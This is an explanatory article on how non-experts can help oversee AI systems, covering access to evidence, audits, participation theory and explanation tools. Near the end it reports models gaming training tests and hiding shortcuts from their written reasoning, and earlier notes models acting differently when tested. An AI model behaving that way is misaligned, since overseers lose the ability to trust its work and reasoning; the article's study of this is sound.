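# Public participation in understanding and overseeing AI systems

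## What does it mean for the public to oversee an AI system?

Public oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the work that people who are not AI experts do to find out how AI systems behave and to hold their makers and operators to account. Some of these systems score or sort people, for example by estimating whether a borrower will repay, picking out welfare claims for investigation, or informing parole decisions. Others are general-purpose, such as chatbots that answer questions on almost any subject and agents that carry out tasks on a computer.

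"The public" covers several groups. Users put questions to a system or work with it. Decision subjects are people a system helps make decisions about, whether or not they use it. For example, a tenant may never see the software that scores her application. Residents chosen by lot sit on citizens' panels, where they hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. Schools, newsrooms and courts act for laypeople and have time, training or legal powers that individuals lack.

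One person can belong to more than one group. In *Democratizing AI*, a 2023 policy brief for the research institute Data & Society, Gilman describes Joe Clark, who lost a food service job during the pandemic and applied for unemployment insurance. The state's online platform required him to upload proof of identity, but it did not fully work on the smartphone he used to get online. Clark both used the platform and depended on it for his income. Gilman defines public participation as giving the people most likely to be affected by a system some influence over its design and use, "including decision-making power". Oversight also includes activities that do not meet this demanding definition. For example, a reporter who tests a chatbot and publishes the results is overseeing it, even though she has no say in its design.

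### Why people have to observe what a model does

An ordinary program does what a programmer wrote. If a food delivery app lets customers tip the driver, a programmer added that function, and another programmer can find it in the code. Most current AI instead uses a neural network, which consists of simple calculating units arranged in layers. Numbers called weights set the strength of the connections between units. During training, software feeds the network a very large number of examples and adjusts the weights whenever the output misses the target. The trained network, or model, may then do the task well even though nobody has written a rule for doing it.

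In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei, who co-founded the AI company Anthropic, acknowledges that AI systems are, in a colleague's phrase, "grown more than they are built". An engineer who looks inside a model sees billions of numbers, and it is not obvious how they produce a summary of a financial document.

So developers, too, learn what a model does largely by testing it, and testing before release has limits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in real use. It adds that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, and a model that does so may behave differently for testers and customers. Even a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks,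 *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns, because companies change the model and the software around it, and users change their habits.

Public agencies also run much simpler systems, including some whose rules a clerk could follow on paper. For these, reading the rules would be enough, but outsiders often cannot get them. Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025) point out in *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* that governments typically commission such technology from private organisations, so secrecy adds to any technical difficulty.

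### Four kinds of evidence

The most accessible evidence about a system is its outputs, such as replies, scores or pictures. Every user of a public chatbot has black-box access, which means being able to give a system inputs and see its outputs, but nothing more.

The operator of an AI system holds its usage logs, which record what real users asked and what they got back. Outsiders can show that a fault exists by collecting outputs themselves, but they usually need the logs to show how many people have encountered it.

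A model's internal computations are its weights and the intermediate values it calculates on the way to an answer. Someone who can examine these as well as the outputs has white-box access. In an example Amodei gives, researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They could trace a step in which the representation of "Dallas" activated one for "Texas", and a later step that led to "Austin".

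Company documents include the instructions a developer wrote for the system, descriptions of the training data, internal test results and the minutes of the meeting that approved the launch. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls access to such material "outside-the-box" access.

Black-box access lets an investigator see only a system's outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as the least that an examination needs, because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' argument that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous examination. There are far too many possible inputs to try them all. An outsider also cannot study the parts of a system separately, so a filter that blocks bad answers may hide a model that still produces them. And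 a developer who knows the test questions can correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

The two common terms for organised testing in this field are "audit" and "red-teaming". An AI audit is a planned examination of a system against stated questions or standards, by its maker or by outsiders. In a user audit, people without AI expertise choose what to test and judge what they find. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system behave badly. An auditor of a benefits service might put 200 ordinary claimants' questions to it and check the answers against the law, while a red-teamer might try to trick it into disclosing somebody else's file. Readers can tell little from the word "audit" alone about how much the auditor saw. Brundage and colleagues reserve their term "frontier AI auditing" for work by outside experts with deep access to non-public information,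 access that almost no layperson will ever have.

### One wrong answer, four tasks

The word "overseeing" covers four different jobs: noticing a system's behaviour, interpreting it, judging whether it is acceptable, and compelling a change. An invented example helps to distinguish them.

A state agency puts a chatbot on its website to help people find out whether they can claim a housing benefit. A contractor built it on an AI company's general-purpose model, wrote instructions for it and connected it to a folder of the agency's guidance. Anyone who earned less than $1,500 in the past month qualifies. A cleaner with irregular shifts earned $1,100 in the past month, so she is eligible, but she types that she earned $450 last week. The chatbot multiplies that by four, gets $1,800 and replies that she is ineligible, so she never applies.

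**Noticing.** The cleaner saw the wrong answer, but she had no reason to doubt it. The agency's files contain no refusal, because she never made a claim. Noticing the fault realistically takes someone who sees several cases, such as an adviser at a community centre who hears the same story from three cleaners in a month. A reporter could also come across it by testing the system as different kinds of claimant. The agency has the best chance of noticing because it has the logs, but only if somebody reads them.

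**Interpreting** an error means establishing what triggers it, how widespread it is and where it comes from. The adviser can learn a surprising amount with black-box access. If she enters the same earnings once by the week and once by the month, changing nothing else, and the answer flips, she has found the trigger but not the cause. The model may handle irregular pay badly, the contractor may have told it to convert weekly pay to monthly, or the folder may contain guidance from before a change in the law. A different party would be responsible in each case. She could probably identify the cause from the documents in an afternoon, and the logs would show how many people got the same reply. White-box access requires specialists and is perhaps the least useful of the four kinds of evidence here. The chatbot's own explanation of its mistake would be just another output, and Casper and colleagues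 warn that explanation methods relying only on black-box access are often unreliable.

Judging the cleaner's case is easy. The law sets a monthly limit and the chatbot misapplied it, which a benefits officer or a judge can recognise without knowing what a neural network is. Deciding how to fix the chatbot is harder. The contractor could make it so cautious that it sends everyone with irregular pay to a telephone line with a two-hour wait. Or the contractor could make it more likely to answer "eligible", and some people would then claim money they later have to repay. Choosing between those errors means deciding who should be harmed by them. An engineer has no special authority to decide that, which is one argument for involving laypeople.

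Members of the public also may not agree with one another. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) reports a workshop in Montreal where residents compared pictures of public spaces from two versions of an image generator, one tuned to the preferences of local community groups. Of 2,100 judgments, 700 favoured the tuned version, 300 favoured the original and 1,100 were neutral. Mushkani argues that a city should treat such a large neutral share as information and should not try to eliminate it through training.

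**Compelling a change.** The cleaner can complain, or apply anyway and appeal if the agency turns her down. A newspaper can embarrass the agency. The contractor can rewrite the chatbot's instructions, the agency can switch it off, and a court may be able to order either to act. Correcting future answers doesn't help the people the chatbot has already sent away, and somebody has to go back through the logs to find them.

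Access to information about an AI system does not guarantee that people can understand it or change the system. Murray-Rust and colleagues criticise much of what passes for transparency in public-sector AI because agencies and developers publish technical material that most people cannot follow and that gives them no means of changing anything. People can also force a change with almost nothing to examine. In 2019 the tenants of Atlantic Plaza Towers, a rent-stabilised building in Brooklyn, learned that their landlord planned to replace their keys with facial recognition. The system was not yet running, so they had no outputs to test, but they worried about its accuracy for women and people of colour and about where the data might end up. They protested, hired lawyers and filed a formal complaint, and, as Gilman recounts, the landlord dropped the plan.

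### Arnstein's ladder

The usual scale for how much power participants have comes from *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969). In the 1960s, American federal programmes against urban poverty called for the involvement of the residents they were supposed to help, and cities interpreted this in very different ways. Arnstein, who had been chief adviser on citizen participation for one of the programmes, Model Cities, sorted the results into eight rungs. She held that participation without a redistribution of power is an empty ritual. The last column below applies her rungs to the invented chatbot.

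| Band | Rung | What participants get | The benefits chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-participation | 1. Manipulation | Seats on a committee that exists to win their support | Claimants' names decorate the launch announcement |
| | 2. Therapy | Treatment for their own supposed failings | Claimants who complain get a lesson in phrasing questions |
| Tokenism | 3. Informing | Information, with no channel for reply | A notice warns that answers may contain errors |
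| | 4. Consultation | A chance to give views, with no assurance that they count | The agency runs a satisfaction survey |
| | 5. Placation | A right to advise, while others decide | Two claimants join an advisory board |
| Citizen power | 6. Partnership | Shared decisions, under rules that neither side can change alone | A claimants' group and the agency approve each update together |
| | 7. Delegated power | A majority of votes, or a veto | Claimants can have the chatbot switched off |
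| | 8. Citizen control | Full charge of the programme | A claimants' organisation runs the service and hires the contractor |

*The Right to AI* (2025) places the users of AI systems on the informing or consultation rungs of Arnstein's ladder at best. When an organisation consults people for appearance's sake and gives them no influence over the result, critics call it participation-washing, and Arnstein called it "window-dressing".

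The ladder measures how much power participants have, not how good the results are. In one of Arnstein's examples, planners in Denver assumed that poor residents needed consumer education because local shopkeepers overcharged them. The residents explained that those shopkeepers also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead. Consultation, the fourth rung, worked in this case. Arnstein also conceded that real programmes might need 150 rungs, and that neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single bloc.

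Later schemes classify participation differently. The political scientist Archon Fung's typology, which *Voices in the Loop* (2026) discusses alongside the ladder, separates who takes part, how they deliberate and what authority they hold. A panel might do well on the first two and have no authority. *Lost in Translation* (2025) explains that the spectrum of participation published by IAP2, a practitioners' association, helps organisers choose a level for a given process. On this spectrum, informing people is a legitimate choice, whereas Arnstein regarded it as tokenism if participation went no further.

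Her article also gives useful examples of the role of technical knowledge, which matters a great deal for AI. At a planning meeting in Providence, Rhode Island, black residents objected that the city had proposed four small playgrounds for the white district and two for theirs. An official replied with a long explanation of costs per square foot that most of the residents could not follow. They endorsed the plan, although federal observers could see that fairer options existed. In Philadelphia, residents refused to endorse the city's application until they had rewritten the part describing their role. They won five of the eleven seats on the policy committee, a right to review plans before they went to the city council, and more than $20,000 a month, part of which paid for their own planners and technicians.

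## Why involve people who are not AI experts, and why not?

Philadelphia's residents hired their own planners and technicians, which raises the question of why the public should help oversee AI if the work takes expertise. Advocates of public involvement give four main reasons: people know things about their own lives that testers do not; technical skill does not settle what behaviour is acceptable; laypeople do not depend on AI companies for pay or access; and people with power behave better when others can challenge them. Each reason applies to a different part of the work and often to different people, so the case for involving the public can be strong for some tasks and groups and weak for others.

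### Lippmann and Dewey

The dispute is a century old. Walter Lippmann, an American journalist who had worked on propaganda in the First World War, doubted that citizens could follow public affairs. In *The Phantom Public* (1925) he complained that he could not find time to form "an opinion worth expressing on every question which confronts a self-governing community", and that he had met nobody who could. He therefore wanted specialists to govern and gave the public a narrow role. He argued that the public has an interest in having rules that people follow, and that it can use votes, strikes or boycotts to support officials who enforce an old rule or propose a new one that is needed.

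In his reply, *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), the philosopher John Dewey agreed that investigation is work for experts. Most people do not need the skill to carry it out, but they do need to be able to judge how the findings bear on their common concerns. Dewey also argued that experts cannot work out alone what people need. The person wearing the shoe knows where it pinches, he wrote, even if the shoemaker knows best how to mend it. If the masses cannot tell the experts what they need, government by experts becomes, in Dewey's words, "an oligarchy managed in the interests of the few".

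Lippmann and Dewey disagreed more about whether investigators need the public than about who should investigate. Lippmann would not have expected the cleaner in the benefits example to inspect the chatbot. Dewey would have added that the agency will be slow to learn how people with irregular shifts describe their pay unless she, or someone like her, has a way to tell it.

Organisers of public red-teaming events have to decide whether they want instrumental or deliberative feedback. Instrumental feedback helps developers improve a system. Adversarial Nibbler, a public challenge that began in July 2023, collected a wide range of failures in image generators so that researchers could evaluate the models' safety. Deliberative feedback is part of a wider conversation about what a technology should do in people's lives, and can be worthwhile even if no model changes. In February 2024, an event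 in Greenwood, a district of Tulsa, Oklahoma, combined red-teaming with discussion of how AI might affect key areas of Black life.

One event can be used both to find faults and to deliberate, but the two purposes need different measures of success. For finding faults, developers can count how many they have corrected. For deliberation, it matters more whether participants could raise their own concerns, including whether anyone should build the system. If a company converts residents' worries into a "policy violation rate", some worries become easier to act on, but the company loses those that don't fit the measure.

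### Knowledge of one's own circumstances

People who use an AI system or are subject to it know things about their circumstances that testers do not. Whether the system works depends partly on those circumstances, so testers who leave these people out will miss faults they could have caught. This is the knowledge argument, and its best-known support comes from sheep farming.

In *Misunderstood Misunderstanding* (1992), the sociologist Brian Wynne described the effects of the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident on Cumbria, in north-west England. Rain had brought radioactive caesium down on the hills. Government scientists expected the contamination to fall quickly, and ministers banned the movement and slaughter of sheep for three weeks. The scientists had based their forecast on clay soils, which lock caesium up. But in the acid, peaty soils of the hills, plants kept absorbing it and sheep kept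 eating the plants. Some farms remained under restrictions until 2012.

The farmers didn't know the chemistry of caesium either, but they knew a lot about sheep. The scientists fenced some sheep into plots to test whether spreading a clay mineral on the ground would reduce contamination. The farmers objected that hill sheep are used to roaming, so they would lose condition in a pen and spoil the experiment. According to Wynne, the scientists later abandoned the experiment for much the same reason.

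Two other sociologists, Harry Collins and Robert Evans, accept this account but reject the lesson usually drawn from it. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), they argue that the farmers should count as specialists without certificates, not as laypeople. The farmers had "contributory expertise", which is enough skill to add to the work of a field. Collins and Evans distinguish this from "interactional expertise", which is enough to hold an informed conversation with specialists but not to do their work. A Londoner who bought Cumbrian lamb had neither. They conclude that people should get a hearing on technical questions because of what they know, while every citizen has a claim to one on political questions.

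Wynne replied in 2003 that experts have often chosen the question before involving the public, and that the public may reject that question. Many Cumbrian farmers suspected that some of the caesium came from the nearby Sellafield nuclear site, where a reactor had caught fire in 1957. An inquiry that considered only fallout from Chernobyl would not have settled whether they were right.

Wynne's reply is a good reason to let outsiders help set the agenda, but it does not show that people in general have useful technical knowledge. The knowledge argument supports involving particular people, such as a cleaner who knows how workers with irregular shifts talk about their earnings, which a resident chosen at random probably does not know. *Provocation on Expertise in Social Impact Evaluations of Generative AI (and Beyond)* (2024) makes a similar argument and calls people with lived experience of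 a matter "experiential experts". Its example is a researcher who interviewed villagers in rural Togo about their privacy concerns over the collection and use of mobile phone data. It recommends that evaluators work out whose experience is missing, seek those people out and ask them about the subjects they are well placed to know.

*How public involvement can improve the science of AI* (Matias and Price, 2025) makes the fullest case for involving the public in AI research. It names five areas where the public can help: equipoise (in which people who disagree commit to a shared process and accept its outcome), measurement, explanation, inference and the interpretation of results. HRDAG's *New Research Shows Community Engagement Improves the Validity and Reliability* (2025), a summary from the human rights data group that Price directs, illustrates measurement with an example from health care.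 A researcher may use spending as a stand-in for health because it is easy to track, but patients can point out that spending also falls when sick people stop going to the doctor.

In HRDAG's *The Data are Clear* (2025), Price describes how volunteers helped analyse complaints against Chicago police officers. For a long time the police published only their own summaries of the complaints. In 2020, after a lawsuit by the Invisible Institute, a local journalism organisation, a judge ordered them to release the complaints themselves. Hundreds of volunteers read the documents in groups and sorted some of them by hand, and two data specialists used the volunteers' categories to train a model that sorted the rest. Incidents that volunteers classed as sexual assault or rape had appeared in the police summaries as something more routine, such as an inappropriate search. Volunteers also noticed how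 often people complained that the police had not responded to missing-person reports. This led to an investigation that won a Pulitzer Prize.

The Chicago volunteers clearly found something that mattered, but their work is only indirect evidence about overseeing AI, because they were using the model to examine the police. Price also doesn't compare the volunteers with trained researchers, who might have recognised a rape just as well. Matias and Price support the claim that public involvement *can* improve an evaluation, but these cases are not enough to establish HRDAG's broader claim that it does improve the science of AI. User audits provide more direct evidence.

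### Deciding what is acceptable

Technical skill does not settle whether the benefits chatbot should risk wrongly discouraging claimants or wrongly encouraging them. According to the legitimacy argument, the people who will live with that choice should therefore have a say in it.

Engineers may lack authority over values, but it doesn't follow that the public has it, since moral philosophers or lawyers could also claim it. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) compares democratic approaches, in which affected people determine the rules an AI system should follow, with "epistocratic" ones, which defer to experts on ethics and other norms. Reasonable people disagree deeply about such rules, so nobody can simply prove that one set is correct. Giving everyone affected a say might justify the rules politically where a theoretical justification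 is missing.

One argument for involving the public is that large groups reach better answers, which Condorcet's jury theorem makes precise. Suppose voters choose independently between a right and a wrong option, and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right. A majority of three voters is right about 65 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent. As the group grows, the figure approaches 100 per cent. But if each voter has only a 40 per cent chance, the majority of 101 is right about 2 per cent of the time. The theorem also does not apply if voters are not independent, for example because they all read the same misleading article. Steingrüber and Baum add that the theorem could support consulting a large group of experts instead, and that it requires a correct answer to exist, which is a problem for anyone whose argument starts from doubt that moral questions have one.

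The other defence does not depend on results. If an AI system enforces values that its users reject, its makers may be coercing them. Steingrüber and Baum argue that anyone who prefers democratic to expert control on this ground has to establish four things:

1. An AI system's rules can coerce people.
2. Such coercion would be unjustified.
3. A democratic process could justify it.
4. Experts could not prevent or justify it in some other way.

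The arguments for involving non-experts face objections. An AI assistant that refuses to buy meat does not coerce someone who can easily use another assistant or walk to a shop. Democratic procedures rest on values that some people reject, and if everybody has to agree, they may agree on too little to regulate anything. Experts could make sure that people can choose among several differently designed systems. They could also weight each moral theory by how credible it is and choose the option with the highest weighted score. Steingrüber and Baum favour a mixture of expert judgement and targeted participation, with safeguards against monopoly.

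Under their test, the coercion argument is much stronger for systems that governments use on people than for most consumer products. A person who dislikes one company's chatbot can usually try another, but someone who needs a housing benefit cannot apply to another state. The argument would be stronger for consumer products if one assistant became the standard way to shop.

Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, put more weight on how decision-makers treat people. They cite research in which people were more satisfied with a decision, even an unfavourable one, when they thought the process was fair. It mattered to people that they had a chance to be heard and saw signs that the decision-maker was willing to consider their needs. In an experiment by Lee and colleagues (2019), an algorithm divided goods among the members of a group. Explaining how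 the algorithm worked did not make it seem fairer, but letting participants try out and discuss other divisions did, even though 80 per cent of the groups kept the original one.

The discussion may have made people feel respected, or it may have shown them that no better division was available. Either way, the experiment measured only whether a process seemed fair. An organisation could misuse the finding for participation-washing. Wielinga and Buijsman therefore demand that decision-makers give participants' views due weight as well as hear them.

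### Independence from AI companies

An auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason to soften bad news, and so does a researcher who needs a company's permission to study its model. Most laypeople have no contract or permission to lose, so they can report what they find more freely. This argument is plausible, but it applies to anyone without a stake, including a government inspector or a publicly funded academic, so it is not a reason to prefer people who lack training.

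Participants can also easily lose their independence. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, describe how companies that consult the public tend to keep control by deciding what is open for discussion, often a single policy or part of the user interface, and whether to follow the advice. Participants may speak frankly but never get the chance to ask whether the product should exist.

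Another problem is that decision subjects may depend on the system's operator, even if they have no ties to its maker. Wielinga and Buijsman point out that people may not feel free to decline an invitation from a public body that decides important matters in their lives. For the same reason, the cleaner might hesitate to criticise the agency that could help pay her rent.

### The power to challenge

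Cohen and Suzor argue that people outside a company need ways to contest its decisions, because decision-makers respond better when others can challenge them. The public interest has no settled definition, and whoever interprets it for an AI system will sometimes make mistakes or leave people out. This argument does not require the public to be wise, impartial or even in agreement. The idea comes from political theory. Robert Dahl argued that opposition keeps elected governments responsive, and Philip Pettit emphasised bodies such as courts and ombudsmen, through which citizens can challenge decisions between elections.

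Cohen and Suzor think polls and organised discussions are not enough on their own. A majority may not recognise a threat that mainly affects a minority, and a discussion that aims at consensus can hide who gave way. When Anthropic recruited 1,000 Americans in 2023 to propose and vote on rules for its model Claude, people outside that group still needed a way to object to the result.

Cohen and Suzor list conditions for effective challenge, including the ability to organise, a separation of powers, and information that does not come from the organisation under challenge. Organising was easier for the tenants of Atlantic Plaza Towers because they shared a building and a landlord. People who get the same bad advice from a chatbot may live in different countries and never learn of one another. Dewey thought the main difficulty of democracy was how "a scattered, mobile and manifold public" could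 come to recognise itself.

A challenge can also be mistaken, and it can delay a system that would have helped people. Cohen and Suzor accept that not every decision should be open to the same people or to the same degree. The people who review challenges must be able to reject bad ones.

### Himmelreich's case against broad participation

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes the demand that more people take part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. He argues that wider participation rests on weak grounds, duplicates existing institutions, takes too many resources, creates moral problems of its own and is the wrong remedy for injustice.

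Whether the grounds for participation are weak depends on whether the power lies with AI or with the institutions that use it. Himmelreich argues that AI never has a pervasive effect by itself, because it always works inside an institution that already has the relevant powers. A housing agency, for example, decides who gets a benefit whether or not it uses a chatbot. Wielinga and Buijsman reply that social networks and search engines have their reach only because of their algorithms. They add that civil servants in Dutch municipalities have introduced algorithms on their own authority, without a political decision that citizens could have influenced.

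Wielinga and Buijsman also do not accept that existing institutions make participation redundant. Europeans elect governments that pass laws on AI, but a law leaves many choices open. A law requiring watermarks on AI-generated text, for example, would not mean that voters had decided companies may replace their translators with AI. They agree that no further democratic decision is needed when a law settles a matter and the process that produced it took proper account of those affected.

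Himmelreich's argument about resources is stronger. Participation takes resources, and the most marginalised people lack "the time, the money, the relevant social capital" to take part. Wielinga and Buijsman share this worry. They borrow a comparison from the philosopher Gaile Pohlhaus, who likens some invitations to expecting wheelchair users to become architects so that buildings will have ramps. An AI company could similarly collect free advice from the people its product harms and keep the benefit. Wielinga and Buijsman would pay participants and involve them more in governing systems than in designing them, because design takes more work. Some people will still be too ill or too busy to take part, and someone else will have to represent their interests.

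Himmelreich also calls broad participation "morally myopic", because it creates blind spots of its own. The warning is fair, although the scientists in Cumbria had blind spots too. A vote will not necessarily correct the injustice of a hiring system that discriminates. Wielinga and Buijsman think a process in which the harmed groups had real influence would probably help, but they concede that there may be better remedies.

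Himmelreich would rather make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. Much of public oversight fits with that proposal, because it requires far less than giving people a say in every decision. A claimant can test a chatbot and report a wrong answer without sitting on a design committee, and even an exemplary agency would need to hear from her. The objections apply more strongly to standing bodies that expect unpaid people to follow a system for years.

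### Ignorance, manipulation and loud voices

Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) answer the sceptics more broadly in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*. They identify eight "traps", sceptical arguments that look plausible at first but turn out to be misconceptions. They conclude that democratising AI may have real drawbacks, but that people should not dismiss it prematurely and on bad grounds.

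Lippmann's complaint about time and knowledge seems to apply even more strongly to AI, since many elected officials do not understand the systems either. Zimmermann answers in *How to really democratize AI* that citizens do not all need to become AI experts. Journalists and activists can find the facts and explain the choices in terms others can follow. Some public ignorance also results from how institutions present their purchases. Several German states use police software from the American company Palantir under bland names that obscure its origin, such as HessenData in Hesse and VeRA in Bavaria. Relying on journalists and activists greatly reduces what each citizen has to learn, but citizens still have to judge which of them to trust.

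Manipulation is a harder problem because AI can be used to carry it out. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) acknowledges that AI makes large-scale deception and persuasion possible and concentrates power in those who control it. AI can also make participation easier and reveal agreement that partisan language hides. The paper endorses a proposal by Lazar and Manuali (2024) to keep language models at arm's length from formal democratic procedures and use them to help citizens find information and organise. The need for distance is especially clear in oversight, where the company under examination might also supply the tool that summarises the public's views.

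Zimmermann concedes that misinformation and covert influence damage democratic decisions, but argues that control by corporate boards and technical elites is worse. Her remedy is to repair newsrooms and civic groups. She does little to show that corporate control is worse, and it may not be for every decision. A misinformed public, for example, would be a poor judge of whether a security patch works.

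Open invitations also tend to attract people with spare time and strong opinions, and organisers can mistake the loudest of them for the public. Organisers can instead choose participants by lot or reserve places for the groups most affected, though each method has drawbacks. Wielinga and Buijsman note that people may accept elected representatives more readily, while representatives chosen by lot may resemble them more closely. How much the choice of participants matters depends on the task. A single obsessive user's motives are irrelevant if she finds that the chatbot mishandles weekly wages and others can reproduce the error, but they matter if she claims to speak for claimants about which errors they would rather risk.

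### Which argument supports which task

People's knowledge of their own circumstances helps most with noticing a fault and with one part of interpreting it, finding the trigger. It helps little with tracing the error to the model, the contractor's instructions or an outdated document. A benefits adviser who hears the same story from three cleaners has this knowledge, while a random sample of residents mostly lacks it.

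The legitimacy argument applies to judging, and only where law and fact leave a real choice. Whether $1,100 is less than $1,500, for example, needs no deliberation. A panel chosen by lot makes sense for choosing between two kinds of error, because its members are entitled to a say as people who live under the rule, whatever they know about the software.

Independence also makes people more willing to tell others what they have noticed. It makes their judgements more credible too, provided that they depend on neither the system's maker nor its operator.

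Contestation is the only one of the four arguments that supports forcing a change. It works only if a court, a regulator or the agency itself has to respond.

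## Can people without technical training understand an explanation of an AI system?

People who want to challenge a decision usually need to know something about how it was made. In this field, an explanation is an account of why an AI system produced an output, for someone who has to judge or contest it. Some laws give people a right to an explanation. After refusing a loan, a bank might send the applicant a list of the factors that most affected the decision, or a counterfactual, which describes a change that would have reversed it. Chatbot users can often read the model's written reasoning, and a few public websites display parts of a model's internal workings.

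To find out whether people understand an AI system, researchers can see whether they predict its answer correctly in another case or notice when it has made a mistake. This is more informative than asking whether an explanation is clear, because people may find it clear and still draw a false conclusion.

### One refused loan, explained twice

Suppose a bank uses a model to estimate how likely applicants are to repay, and lends when the estimate is at least 80 per cent. One applicant owes $9,000 on credit cards and started her job eight months ago. The model's estimate for her is 70 per cent, so the bank refuses her a loan.

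A common tool for listing the factors is SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), which uses a method from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. The software replaces parts of her application with other applicants' details and records how the estimate moves. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that the model considers only debt and time in the job, and that the software compares her with one typical applicant. It runs the model four times:

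| Credit card debt | Time in job | Estimated chance of repaying |
|---|---|---|
| $3,000 (typical) | 5 years (typical) | 84% |
| $9,000 (hers) | 5 years (typical) | 78% |
| $3,000 (typical) | 8 months (hers) | 80% |
| $9,000 (hers) | 8 months (hers) | 70% |

Her estimate is 70, 14 points below the typical applicant's 84, and SHAP divides that gap between the two factors. If the software changes the debt first, the debt lowers the estimate from 84 to 78, or 6 points. If it changes the time in the job first, the debt lowers the estimate from 80 to 70, or 10 points. SHAP takes the average, so debt accounts for 8 points. The same calculation for time in the job gives 4 and 8, so it accounts for the other 6.

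Without knowing any game theory, the woman can tell from this list that both factors counted against her, and she can check the facts. If she actually owes $900, she has found an error worth appealing.

But the list is a poor guide to what she should do next. She needs 10 more points, and cutting her debt to $3,000 would raise her score to 80, enough for the bank to lend. From the list, she might reasonably expect to regain only 8 points, reach 78 and be refused again. The SHAP values are correct, but a large debt and a new job together lower her score by more than the sum of their separate effects, and a list with one number per factor cannot show that.

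A counterfactual for the same refusal might read, "You would have been approved if you had owed $3,000." Software finds it by trying altered versions of the application until the decision changes. Pamuk explains in *Beyond Transparency* that a useful counterfactual involves a small change to something the person can control, so it should not involve a different race or gender. The method needs only black-box access, so a bank can use it without revealing its model.

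The woman now has a target, but it may no longer apply by the time she reaches it. Paying off $6,000 might take her two years, and by then the bank may have retrained the model or raised its threshold. There may also be a route to approval that she would find much easier, such as a debt of $5,000 and two years in the job, but whoever set up the software decided which counterfactual she would see. She also doesn't learn whether the bank has good grounds for treating people in new jobs as a risk.

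### Babic and Cohen on after-the-fact explanations

Some explanation tools describe an imitation of the model. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) makes many altered copies of a case, runs them through the real model and fits a simple formula to the outputs to serve as the explanation. It chooses the formula with the lowest total of two penalties, one for differing from the real model on cases close to the original and one for being complicated.

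Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, argue that such explanations often cannot guide people's actions or reveal the actual grounds of a decision. They imagine a law school that admits students based on their college grade average and their score on the LSAT, the entrance test. A neural network separates suitable from unsuitable applicants along a curve, and a LIME-style tool approximates the curve with a straight line. The line nearly matches the curve for applicants close to the average, but for a student with a very high LSAT score of 175, it implies that a grade average of about 3.0 would be enough, when the network requires at least 3.4. If she relied on the line and reapplied with a 3.2, the school would reject her again.

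LIME would in practice draw a new line for each applicant, which should make it more accurate for that applicant. Babic and Cohen accept this but think it makes matters worse, because an explanation that varies from one applicant to the next cannot be the rule the school applied to all of them. They compare it to a date rejecting a man on the grounds that he is under six feet tall. A month later, he learns that the same person is seriously dating someone who is 5 feet 8 inches. His height was consistent with the rejection, but it cannot have been the real reason.

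Their alternative is to use a model simple enough to understand in the first place, and to be open about any loss of accuracy. In the law school example, a simple weighted sum of the two numbers makes nine mistakes on 150 students, while the neural network makes six. Laypeople can have a view on whether a rule that every applicant can check is worth three extra mistakes.

The criticism applies most strongly to imitations. If the bank ran the woman's altered application through its real model, the counterfactual is true of that model, even if it leaves other things out. She could reasonably ask the bank whether it did.

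### A model's written reasoning

Many chatbots write out a series of steps before they answer, which developers call a chain of thought. This is probably the most inviting kind of explanation for a layperson, because it is in ordinary language and concerns her own question. It can also help people spot errors. If the benefits chatbot had written "$450 a week makes $1,800 a month", the cleaner might have noticed that it was assuming four weeks of equal pay. But a model generates these steps in much the same way as it generates its answers, and they may not mention everything that influenced the result.

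Models in training sometimes find shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task. For example, a model might write a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected results. Developers penalise this behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which the penalty accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning.

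Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the training run, terms related to shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggested shortcuts became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent. Someone who checked only the reasoning would have missed a growing share of the shortcuts and believed that the model was improving. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, so the penalty was probably responsible for the decline.

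The run was small and did not contribute to any model in Google's products, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often a commercial chatbot conceals something. Even at the end of the run, nearly two-thirds of the model's shortcuts were mentioned in its reasoning. A layperson can therefore treat an admission in the reasoning as good evidence of a problem, but the absence of one offers little reassurance.

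Some newer models may also give readers less to check. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that safety researchers believed OpenAI's Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written a 2025 paper asking developers to report such changes.

### Public tools for looking inside a model

Researchers can also directly examine the numbers a model computes internally. One method is to train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break these numbers down into patterns known as features, with only a few active at a time. Researchers collect the passages that activate a feature most strongly and use a language model to generate a possible label for it, such as "Bible verses".

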